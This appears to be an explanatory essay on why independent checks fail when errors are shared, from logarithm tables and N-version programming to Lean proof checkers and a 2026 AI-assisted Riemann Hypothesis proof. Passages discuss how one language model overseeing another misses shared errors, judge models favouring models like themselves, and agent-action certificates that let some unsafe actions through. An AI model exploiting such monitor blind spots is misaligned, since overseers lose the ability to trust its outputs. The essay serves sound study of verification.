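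Nineteen European tables thus provided roughly as much evidence as one. Campbell-Kelly says that for nearly 300 years all published logarithm tables came, directly or indirectly, from Briggs and Vlacq. Comparing the tables could still catch printing mistakes, because printers in Berlin and London made different ones, but it could not catch errors copied from Vlacq. Agreement between two tables is evidence only for the stages of production at which they are independent.

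### The error that Babbage missed

Babbage had this problem himself. His printer set his logarithms from Callet's edition of 1795 rather than from new calculations, and readers then compared the proofs nine times with the tables of Callet, Hutton, Vega, Briggs, William Gardiner and Taylor. Campbell-Kelly traces Babbage's sources back to Briggs and Vlacq.

In 1872 a reader in Milwaukee found that the last digit of the logarithm of 52943 was wrong in a new table by Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician. Sang had calculated only the logarithms above 100,000 himself, so he looked elsewhere for the source of the error. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, he traced it to a misprint in Vlacq's table, an 8 in place of a 4. The error had passed into the tables of Taylor, Callet and Hutton, and into the 1841 printing of Babbage's. Babbage had corrected the six shared errors he knew about, but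 not this one. At least three of the tables that his readers used to check the entry had the same wrong digit.

The upper end of Babbage's table was worse. Vega's logarithms stopped at 100,000, so one of the nine readings checked the last 8,000 entries against Callet's table again, which the printer had copied. Roegel remarks that Callet never worried about the accuracy of the last digit there. Twentieth-century bibliographers had Babbage's table read against one from 1910 and found two serious errors and 450 wrong last digits. They still called it one of the most accurate tables ever printed, but recommended the 1910 table for numbers above 100,000.

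Vega's table had none of the six errors, so anyone using Babbage's test would have taken it for an independent calculation. Sang showed in 1874 that it was not. He had computed logarithms from scratch to fifteen places, and *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* compares them with Vlacq's for the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000. Vlacq's table had 42 errors in those 10,000 entries, two misprints and forty errors in the last place. Vega had corrected one misprint and copied everything else, including all forty last-place errors.

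Six of those forty were easy to find. The decimals of a logarithm don't change when the number is multiplied by ten, so the logarithm of 22,200 has the same decimals as that of 2,220, which was printed correctly earlier in the same book. Vega kept the wrong version anyway. He had removed the errors people knew about, and with them the evidence that he had copied, so the absence of known shared errors is a poor test of independence.

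### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copying completely explains the logarithm tables, so they don't show what happens when people work separately. That question matters for N-version programming, which software engineers began to discuss in 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times. Software faults come from design mistakes instead of wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare hardware doesn't immediately carry over to them.

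By the 1980s people relied on this method. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed. Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Both responses made disagreements safe, but comparing the programs gave no protection against a mistake they shared.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They noted that two earlier experiments had counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed, which hid any errors the versions shared. They instead compared every answer with that of a separate reference program that had already been through several million tests.

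Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email, so that nobody would pass on a hint in conversation. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before it counted as finished. The experimenters then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 intermediate and final results, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

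Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet as many as eight programs failed together on some inputs. If each program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them actually had, eight or more would have failed together on about one input in five billion. The chance of seeing this even once in a million tests would be about one in 5,000. Knight and Leveson's statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but they limited that conclusion, which Ganssle quotes, to "the particular problem" they had programmed.

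The experimenters had expected something like this, because people tend to go wrong in the same places, such as the boundary between two cases, even when they have never met. When the experimenters asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. In the terms used above, *p* is not the same for every entry. Many versions have a high *p* on the same hard input, so multiplying their average failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

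Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers, in which case comparing the answers will reveal the error. How much this helps depends on the kind of output. The final launch decision is either yes or no, so two programs that both get it wrong must give the same answer, and *a* is 1.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The fairest reservation is that the programmers were students, most with only a few months of paid experience, and all worked on one problem. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, but Knight and Leveson also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. Two programs whose failures overlap somewhat can still be much safer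 than one, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and include shared errors when estimating its reliability.

The overlap in errors is hardest to measure where it matters most, in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in such systems. A joint failure that happens once in a billion hours is too rare to observe in testing.

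### When one language model checks another

N-version programming stayed a specialist technique largely because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write the versions cheaply. The low cost also makes it tempting to check a long AI-generated analysis by asking a second model whether the first was right.

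Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because their makers train them on much of the same text and often use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

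Goel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. They built a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. They also found that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it, which matters when AI systems act as peer reviewers.

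Agreement between two models is a weaker check when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent and random among three wrong options, they would agree on about 65% of questions, and about 2% of those agreed answers would be wrong. Now suppose that when the first model errs, the second also errs half the time, and that when both err they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on 76% of questions, but about 8% of the agreed answers would be wrong, about four times the rate with independent errors. The check would miss 30% of the first model's wrong answers.

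These measurements have limits. Multiple-choice questions offer so few wrong answers that most mistakes have to match someone else's, whereas two wrong calculations can end in different numbers. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error, which inflates the figure most for the best models. Both studies also used models that their makers have since replaced, so the 60% figure may not hold for the models of 2026. But both studies found the better models more alike, so it would be reckless to assume that the figure has fallen to the level of chance.

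Asking a model to check its own work is weaker still. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent built on the language model GPT-4, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when used as the evaluator. Disagreement between models is still informative, since at least one of them must be wrong, but their agreement deserves much less weight than agreement between two people who learned from different sources.

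### Different methods

The obvious remedy is to use a different method for the second calculation, and Sang's results support this. In a stretch of 10,000 entries, his one new calculation revealed 42 errors that had survived two and a half centuries of reprinting and comparison. Vlacq had worked most of his table to only twelve places, which made the tenth unreliable. Sang worked to fifteen, starting from the logarithms of prime numbers, so he had no reason to go wrong where Vlacq did. In the formula, a different method reduces *c* directly, while having a third person repeat the old method only reduces a term that was already tiny.

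Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that independence is harder to arrange than it sounds. The students could choose their own algorithms and reference books, so the 27 programs did not all use one method, but their failures still overlapped. All the students worked on the same problem, with the same difficult parts, from a single written specification. In another experiment, the programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only". A more serious attempt had two people write separate specifications, then used mathematical techniques to find conflicts between them before anyone wrote a program.

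It therefore helps to choose a second method that cannot repeat a likely mistake in the first. If a language model makes an easy algebra mistake while deriving a formula, a second model may well make it too. A program that puts numbers into both sides of the formula cannot make that mistake, but it will still accept a correct formula for the wrong quantity if whoever wrote it misread the question in the same way. Independent proof checkers work on the same principle and have the same weakness if both receive the same wrong statement. Changing the method does not remove errors that came from the question or the data.

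A second method can also be much shorter than the first. Sang settled the disputed logarithm of 52943 by noticing that 52,943 is 4,813 × 11. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and he already had both to 28 places:

0.682415861677… + 0.041392685158… = 0.723808546835…

Vlacq's table has 0.7238085868. One multiplication and one addition were enough to show that it was wrong.

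## Results that come with a quick check

Sang could settle the logarithm of 52,943 in one line because he noticed that the number has convenient factors. Readers can't count on finding such a shortcut themselves, but some results come with a certificate, which is extra output that lets anyone confirm the result with far less work than it took to produce.

Factoring is a simple example. Suppose a program reports that 1,022,117 is not a prime number. A reader who checked this by dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, would need 169 divisions to find a factor. If the program also prints the factors, 1,009 and 1,013, the reader can confirm the claim with a single multiplication. This check works whether the program found the factors by a clever method, by luck or because of a bug.

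### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Sometimes a reader can test a result easily without any extra output, as Babbage's readers could by subtracting neighbouring entries in a table. Schools used to teach a similar test for multiplication, called casting out nines. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to the algebra book of the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi. The reader adds the digits of each number, repeating this until one digit remains, and then multiplies the digits for the two factors. The product should reduce to the same digit as the answer. For 12 × 13 = 156, the numbers reduce to 3, 4 and 3. Since 3 × 4 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3, the answer passes. But the test never catches swapped digits, so 165 would pass too, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum.

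Choosing the test at random removes the blind spot. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random test for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry in the example below is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The false product C has 51 at the bottom right instead of 50.

| | A | B | True product AB | False product C |
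|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 19, 22 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 43, 51 |

To test C, the reader picks a random vector *r*, a column of zeros and ones. Multiplying B by *r*, and then A by the result, gives A(B*r*). If C really is the product, this must equal C*r*. There are only four possible vectors for matrices this small:

| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Outcome |
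|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Exposes the error |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Exposes the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses it |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses it |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because its zero cancels the column that contains the 51.

A wrong product of any size passes the check at most half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the entry of *r* that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with the rest of *r* fixed, shifts the gap between A(B*r*) and C*r* in that row by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so the check fails for at least one of the two vectors. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 trials, each with a new random vector, is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

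The test also takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. The usual way of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, while one trial takes at most 3*n*². For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is a billion multiplications compared with at most three million, so 20 trials take at most 6% of the original work.

Unlike most checks, this one has a provable false-acceptance rate, and the proof holds whatever mistake produced the wrong answer. Even if a program multiplied matrices correctly only once in a thousand attempts, a product that passed 20 trials would have a 99.9% chance of being right. But the reader has to choose the vectors after receiving C. Someone who knew the reader would use (1, 0) could write a program that prints any numbers in the second column and still passes.

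### Programs that prove their answers

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it takes an input *x* and produces both an answer *y* and a witness *w*, or certificate, which proves that *y* is right for *x*. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts or rejects the answer.

For example, a certifying version of Euclid's method outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The reader checks this equation and that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any number that divides both must then divide 18, so there is no larger common divisor. The reader has to understand this short argument, but doesn't need to know how the program found 4 and −5.

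Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, saw the need for such programs because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake. The algorithm was correct, but they had made an error in programming it. Users had trusted the program partly because they knew the algorithm was correct.

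Their replacement gives evidence for either answer. If the answer is yes, it supplies a layout. If the answer is no, it points to one of two patterns inside the network. One pattern is five points that are all joined to each other, and the other is two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. (The connections may pass through other points on the way.)

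A reader can prove that the five-point pattern, which has ten lines, can't be drawn without a crossing. If it could, Euler's formula (points − lines + faces = 2, counting the outside as a face) would require seven faces. But each face needs at least three lines around it, and each line borders at most two faces, so ten lines allow at most six faces. A theorem guarantees that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of the two patterns, but a reader who can see the pattern doesn't need the theorem to check the result.

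McConnell and colleagues argue that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks, and they know of more than a hundred. The main drawback is the extra design work. Mehlhorn and Näher's first certifying version was much slower than the faulty program on large networks, and they took some time to develop one that was equally fast. The checker may also contain bugs, but it is usually short enough for people to examine closely or even prove correct.

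### Proving that nothing exists

Presenting a solution can be enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out every candidate, and for many problems nobody knows a short way to do that. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an extreme case. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

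Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. They proved the first claim with a colouring, which a computer can check in a second. For the second, they had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

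They wrote the problem as a list of simple rules. For each triple, one rule requires at least one of its numbers to be red, and another requires at least one to be blue. They gave the rules to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy such a list and can record a proof if there is none. They split the problem into a million cases, and 800 processor cores finished the search in about two days. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

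A small program can check this proof because each step is simple. Most lines of the proof state a new rule. The checker assumes that the new rule is false, which fixes the colours of the numbers in it, and works out which other colours the existing rules then force. If some number would have to be both red and blue, the assumption was wrong, and the checker adds the new rule to the existing ones. The proof is complete when the rules force a contradiction without any assumption.

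Such a contradiction occurs at 7,825. Red and blue are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could fix 2,520 as red without missing any essentially different colouring. With 2,520 red, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 has 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², so 7,825 must be blue, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so it must also be red. The proof format has a second kind of step, with its own test, for simplifications like fixing the colour of 2,520.

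This certificate is slow to check. Solving the problem took about 35,000 processor hours, and checking the proof took about 16,000. Few people could download the 200-terabyte proof, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it in another 13,000 processor hours. The checker's main advantage over the solver is its simplicity. It repeats a few easy tests, while the solver relies on elaborate strategies tuned for this problem. The reader also has to trust that the rules express the problem correctly, but the program that wrote them has only 19 lines.

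### A search that left no certificate

Computer searches have answered Lam's problem, whether a projective plane of order 10 exists, without producing a certificate. A projective plane is an arrangement of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. In 1989 Lam, Thiel and Swiercz announced that a computer search had found no such plane. Their search had run for about 27 months on one computer and three months on a Cray supercomputer. A second search, by Roy in 2011, gave the same answer.

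Both searches used programs written specially for the problem, and neither produced a certificate. When Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated the work with SAT solvers, they learned that the earlier code and data no longer existed. They could still compare some published counts, because the 1989 researchers had built up the plane in stages and reported how many partial arrangements they found in each of 45 cases.

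The counts disagreed in eight cases. In seven of them, the 1989 figures were too high, by 2,631 altogether. In the eighth, Lam's team reported 5,958 arrangements where the certified search found 8,040. These errors almost cancel, so the 1989 total of 639,624 differs from the certified total of 639,075 by less than 0.1%. Roy gave only a total, which matched neither.

A count that is too high may only mean that the program did some work twice. The shortfall of 2,082 is more worrying, because a program that skipped those arrangements could have missed a plane. Bright and colleagues could not find out what caused the differences. Their own search covered every arrangement and found no plane, so the 1989 conclusion was right. But the agreement between the first two searches had been weaker evidence than it seemed, because two searches that overlook different things can both find no plane.

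The largest part of the new certificates fills about 110 tebibytes (120 terabytes), and checking it took 33,000 core hours, about twice as long as the search. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) covers another part with about a terabyte of proofs. Readers still have to trust the scripts that translated the problem into rules and some mathematics that nobody has checked by machine, including a theorem from 1974. Bright and colleagues note that other researchers have since removed the need for such trust in the Pythagorean triples result with a formal proof.

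### Asking AI systems for certificates

Several papers published in 2026 propose that AI systems should supply this kind of evidence with their answers. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher demonstrate the idea by asking the language model Claude whether certain numbers are prime. For 474,397,531, Claude ran a short program that tried possible divisors, then answered that the number is prime. To convince a sceptic, it also produced a Pratt certificate. This consists of the prime factors of the number minus one (here 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and a suitable witness.

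The prime 131 shows how such a certificate works. The number one below is 130, or 2 × 5 × 13, and 2 will serve as the witness. The reader divides four powers of 2 by 131 and looks at the remainders:

| Power of 2 | 2¹³⁰ | 2⁶⁵ | 2²⁶ | 2¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 130 | 53 | 107 |

The remainders of successive powers of 2 on division by 131 repeat in a cycle. Because 2¹³⁰ leaves 1, the length of the cycle must divide 130. If it were shorter than 130, it would also divide 65, 26 or 10, and so 2⁶⁵, 2²⁶ or 2¹⁰ would leave 1 too. None does, so the cycle runs through every number from 1 to 130. If one of those numbers, other than 1, divided 131, it would also have to divide a power of 2 and would therefore be even. But 131 is odd and has no even divisors, so it is prime.

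A certificate covers only the exact claim it was made for. One table in the paper omits the first digit of the large number and gives it as 74,397,531, which is divisible by 3.

Bowers and Ludäscher also had an AI system map 40 arguments from the briefs in a US Supreme Court case and write a script to check the map. The script confirms that every link connects two listed arguments. It then prints that the order of the briefs is consistent, but it never compares any of them. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to judge whether they can trust the script. Readers can't trust it on the order of the briefs, which shows why someone should inspect an AI-written checker before relying on it.

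Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes certificates for the actions of AI agents. The method turns a rule into arithmetic in which zero means that an action complies. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches an order for 500 and the payee is supplier 3 or supplier 7. The rule becomes

(amount − 500)² + (payee − 3)² × (payee − 7)² = 0

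Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The product is zero if either supplier matches. A payment of 510 to supplier 7 fails because it gives 100. When the result is zero, a cryptographic proof can convince the checker of this without a full recalculation and without revealing private details. Gabbay outlines the method but doesn't test it on working agents, and warns that a certificate doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

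Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, describe a scheme in which an AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows from signed inputs and published rules. They report working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. They leave aside whether the inputs are genuine, so a valid proof could accompany a tax bill based on a false income.

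A checker's false-acceptance rate can be close to zero for actions that break its stated rules but high for unsafe actions, because the rules may not cover them all. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment in which Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, used Lean to check an AI agent's proposed actions on computer files against written conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe test actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The rest got through, and the system's logs indicated which conditions needed extending.

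### Claims with no known certificate

McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found certifying algorithms for many computing problems. Most scientific claims about data are even harder to certify, because their truth depends on more than a computation. Suppose a study claims that a drug lowers blood pressure. A certificate could show that a program correctly calculated the average change from a file of readings, but not that the staff measured patients properly, that nobody left out inconvenient readings, or that the patients resembled the people who will take the drug.

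Koomullil accepts this limit and certifies only that an output meets a stated condition, given its inputs. Proving that a diagnosis is correct, for example, would require a formal description of the world. For law and empirical science, Bowers and Ludäscher settle for structured arguments that later evidence can overturn. These arguments help a reader find weak points, but checking that an argument is well organised doesn't establish its conclusion. Mathematical results are easier to certify, because a proof written in enough detail is itself a certificate that a proof assistant can check.

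## Machine-checked proofs too long to read

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because referees could no longer check some proofs. The first famous example was the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. No referee could repeat that by hand, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it counts as a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in the proof assistant Coq. It covered the mathematical argument and the programs that worked through the cases, so readers no longer had to take those programs on trust.

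In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. He sent the *Annals of Mathematics* about 300 pages of argument and some three gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but could not certify all of it because they could not check all the computations. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started rewriting the proof so that the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle could check it, and he finished in 2014 with the help of about twenty collaborators.

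Unlike Hales, who wanted to convince the world, Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself, according to a Computational Complexity (2026) review of a book about Lean. Scholze had finished a proof in 2019, which he described to Quanta Magazine (2021) as "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts". He thought he might have missed something, so he asked Lean users to check it, and in 2021 they confirmed the part he was worried about.

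In all these cases, people had worked out the argument before a proof assistant checked it. In November 2026, mathematicians had to judge a proof that its author did not fully understand.

### What the kernel checks

Lean's kernel takes a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language, and a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. Each step in the proof term names the rule or earlier theorem it relies on. Mathematicians rarely write proof terms by hand. They write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and the elaborator, a much larger program than the kernel, works out the term. Carneiro and Wieser (2024) explain in a discussion among Lean users that the elaborator checks its own work but is more likely than the kernel to have bugs. Because the kernel checks the term again, readers don't have to trust the elaborator.

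Take the claim that if a number is even and greater than 10, then it is greater than 10 and even. To prove it, one only has to swap the two halves. The kernel starts with the smallest pieces of the proof term and works out what each one proves:

| Piece of the proof | What it proves | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | *n* is even and *n* > 10 | *h* stands for the assumption |
| Second half of *h* | *n* > 10 | If "P and Q" holds, so does Q |
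| First half of *h* | *n* is even | If "P and Q" holds, so does P |
| The two halves, swapped | *n* > 10 and *n* is even | If P and Q each hold, so does "P and Q" |
| The whole term | If *n* is even and *n* > 10, then *n* > 10 and *n* is even | A proof of Q that assumes P proves "if P, then Q" |

The kernel compares the last line with the formal statement and accepts the proof because they match. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the last line would read "if *n* is even and *n* > 10, then *n* is even and *n* > 10". That is true but isn't the theorem, so the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks a proof with millions of steps the same way.

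Some steps also involve calculation. Lean defines addition by two rules: *a* + 0 is *a*, and adding the number after *b* gives the number after *a* + *b*. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel can apply the second rule twice and the first rule once, which leaves the number two places after 2. This would be too slow for large numbers, so the kernel also contains a faster method for arithmetic, but the extra code might have bugs.

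Every proof rests on axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians pick a member of any non-empty collection. The third lets them group related objects and treat each group as a single object.

Authors can add their own axioms to a Lean proof. Someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for any missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry", so a reader should always ask for the list.

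### Small checkers and their bugs

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built Automath, one of the earliest systems for checking proofs by computer, in the late 1960s. Proof assistants still aim to meet a standard named after him, the de Bruijn criterion. A system meets it if it outputs complete proofs that can be checked by a separate program small enough for a sceptic to write their own. The rest of the system can then be large and complicated, because errors there should not make the checking program accept a false theorem.

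Many people have written their own checkers for Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, compares them on a public website called the *Lean Kernel Arena*. In late November 2026, the site listed 36 checkers. Most were written in Rust or in Lean itself, but others were written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel rejected all of them, as did nanoda and lean4lean, two heavily used alternatives. But nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six.

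Hindustan Times reports that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The arena's results suggest that this depends on the bug. One invalid proof got past six checkers. Judging by their names, two pairs of these are variants of the same program, but that still leaves four projects with the same flaw. People who write programs separately often make mistakes in the same difficult places, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

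A perfect score in the arena doesn't prove that a checker has no bugs. Developers can download the tests and fix their checkers until they pass, so the score mostly measures protection against faults somebody has already thought of. This is why the arena's organisers ask the public for more invalid proofs. On the other hand, some of the tests contain forged parts of a proof, and an ordinary mathematical mistake is unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by chance.

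Someone looking for a bug in a checker is more dangerous than someone who hits one by accident. The bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers, though a third without their bugs would have rejected it. Lean FRO (2026) favours separately written kernels because their disagreements expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Someone still has to find out which kernel is wrong, and it may be the one that rejected the proof. In the arena, lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs, including a long one about the equations of fluid flow.

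Developers can also try to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the reasoning behind lean4lean, a kernel for Lean written in Lean. It is therefore less independent than a kernel written in Rust, as the paper acknowledges. But Lean is a language for both programs and proofs, so mathematicians can use it to prove theorems about the kernel's code. They have verified parts of the kernel this way and have found one bug that could have let a false proof through.

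### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a real number *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

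On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he started serious work on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. A day later the method gave a more general result, covering a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

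Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations and Claude determined how many the argument needed. He admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

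Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional proof. That is about seven times as much code as Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* says that only one file contained any comments. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his description of the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that this had been a joke.

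The result's origin gave few reasons to believe it, so the case for believing Alpöge had to come from the checks. He could not explain all of the result, a language model had supplied crucial steps, and the company that employed him and sold the model was about to go public. The famous problem had also attracted false proofs for more than a century.

### How mathematicians checked it

Mathematicians began checking the files on the day he released them. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) quotes their conclusion: "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,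 kept a public record of his own checks.

They started by compiling the code. As it compiles, Lean runs the author's commands, builds the proof terms and sends them to the kernel. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of others also compiled them successfully. Compiling took about 21 hours on a powerful machine, according to ITHome.

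Compiling a Lean proof is a good way to check a colleague's work, but a poor one if the author might be trying to cheat. Lean files can contain ordinary programs as well as proofs, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in them can spoil the verification or destroy files. For example, the code could interfere with the process that sends proofs to Lean's kernel for checking.

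The solution is to separate the proof from the code that produced it. In a kernel replay, the kernel rechecks the stored proof terms without running the author's commands. For further protection, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof to a file with no executable code and ran several checkers on it, so a malicious program in the original files could not affect these checks.

Mathematicians used at least seven checkers, which the table lists with their arena scores. The arena tested the checkers about a week later, so some versions may differ from those the mathematicians used.

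| Checker | Written in | Result for the Riemann proof | Invalid proofs accepted in the arena (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | C++ | Accepted the files; recheck of the full export still running on 22 November | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s | 0 |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s | 0 (declined to check 3) |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted | 0 (declined to check 3) |
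| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on calculation steps | 0 |
| tenet | C# | Accepted | 0 |
| tenet-jvm | Java | Accepted | 1 |

The running times come from Sutherland's record, as Head Topics reports it. Checking the export took minutes, whereas compiling had taken most of a day, because the checkers received finished proof terms and did not have to work them out. The times are for different machines and programs, so they show only roughly how much time was saved, but the saving was clearly large enough for the proof terms to serve as a certificate.

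menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* also notes that Sutherland's record still listed some complete rechecks as unfinished on 22 November, a day after the joint statement. The communities therefore expressed full confidence before every planned check was complete. This seems reasonable, since several other checkers had already accepted the entire proof.

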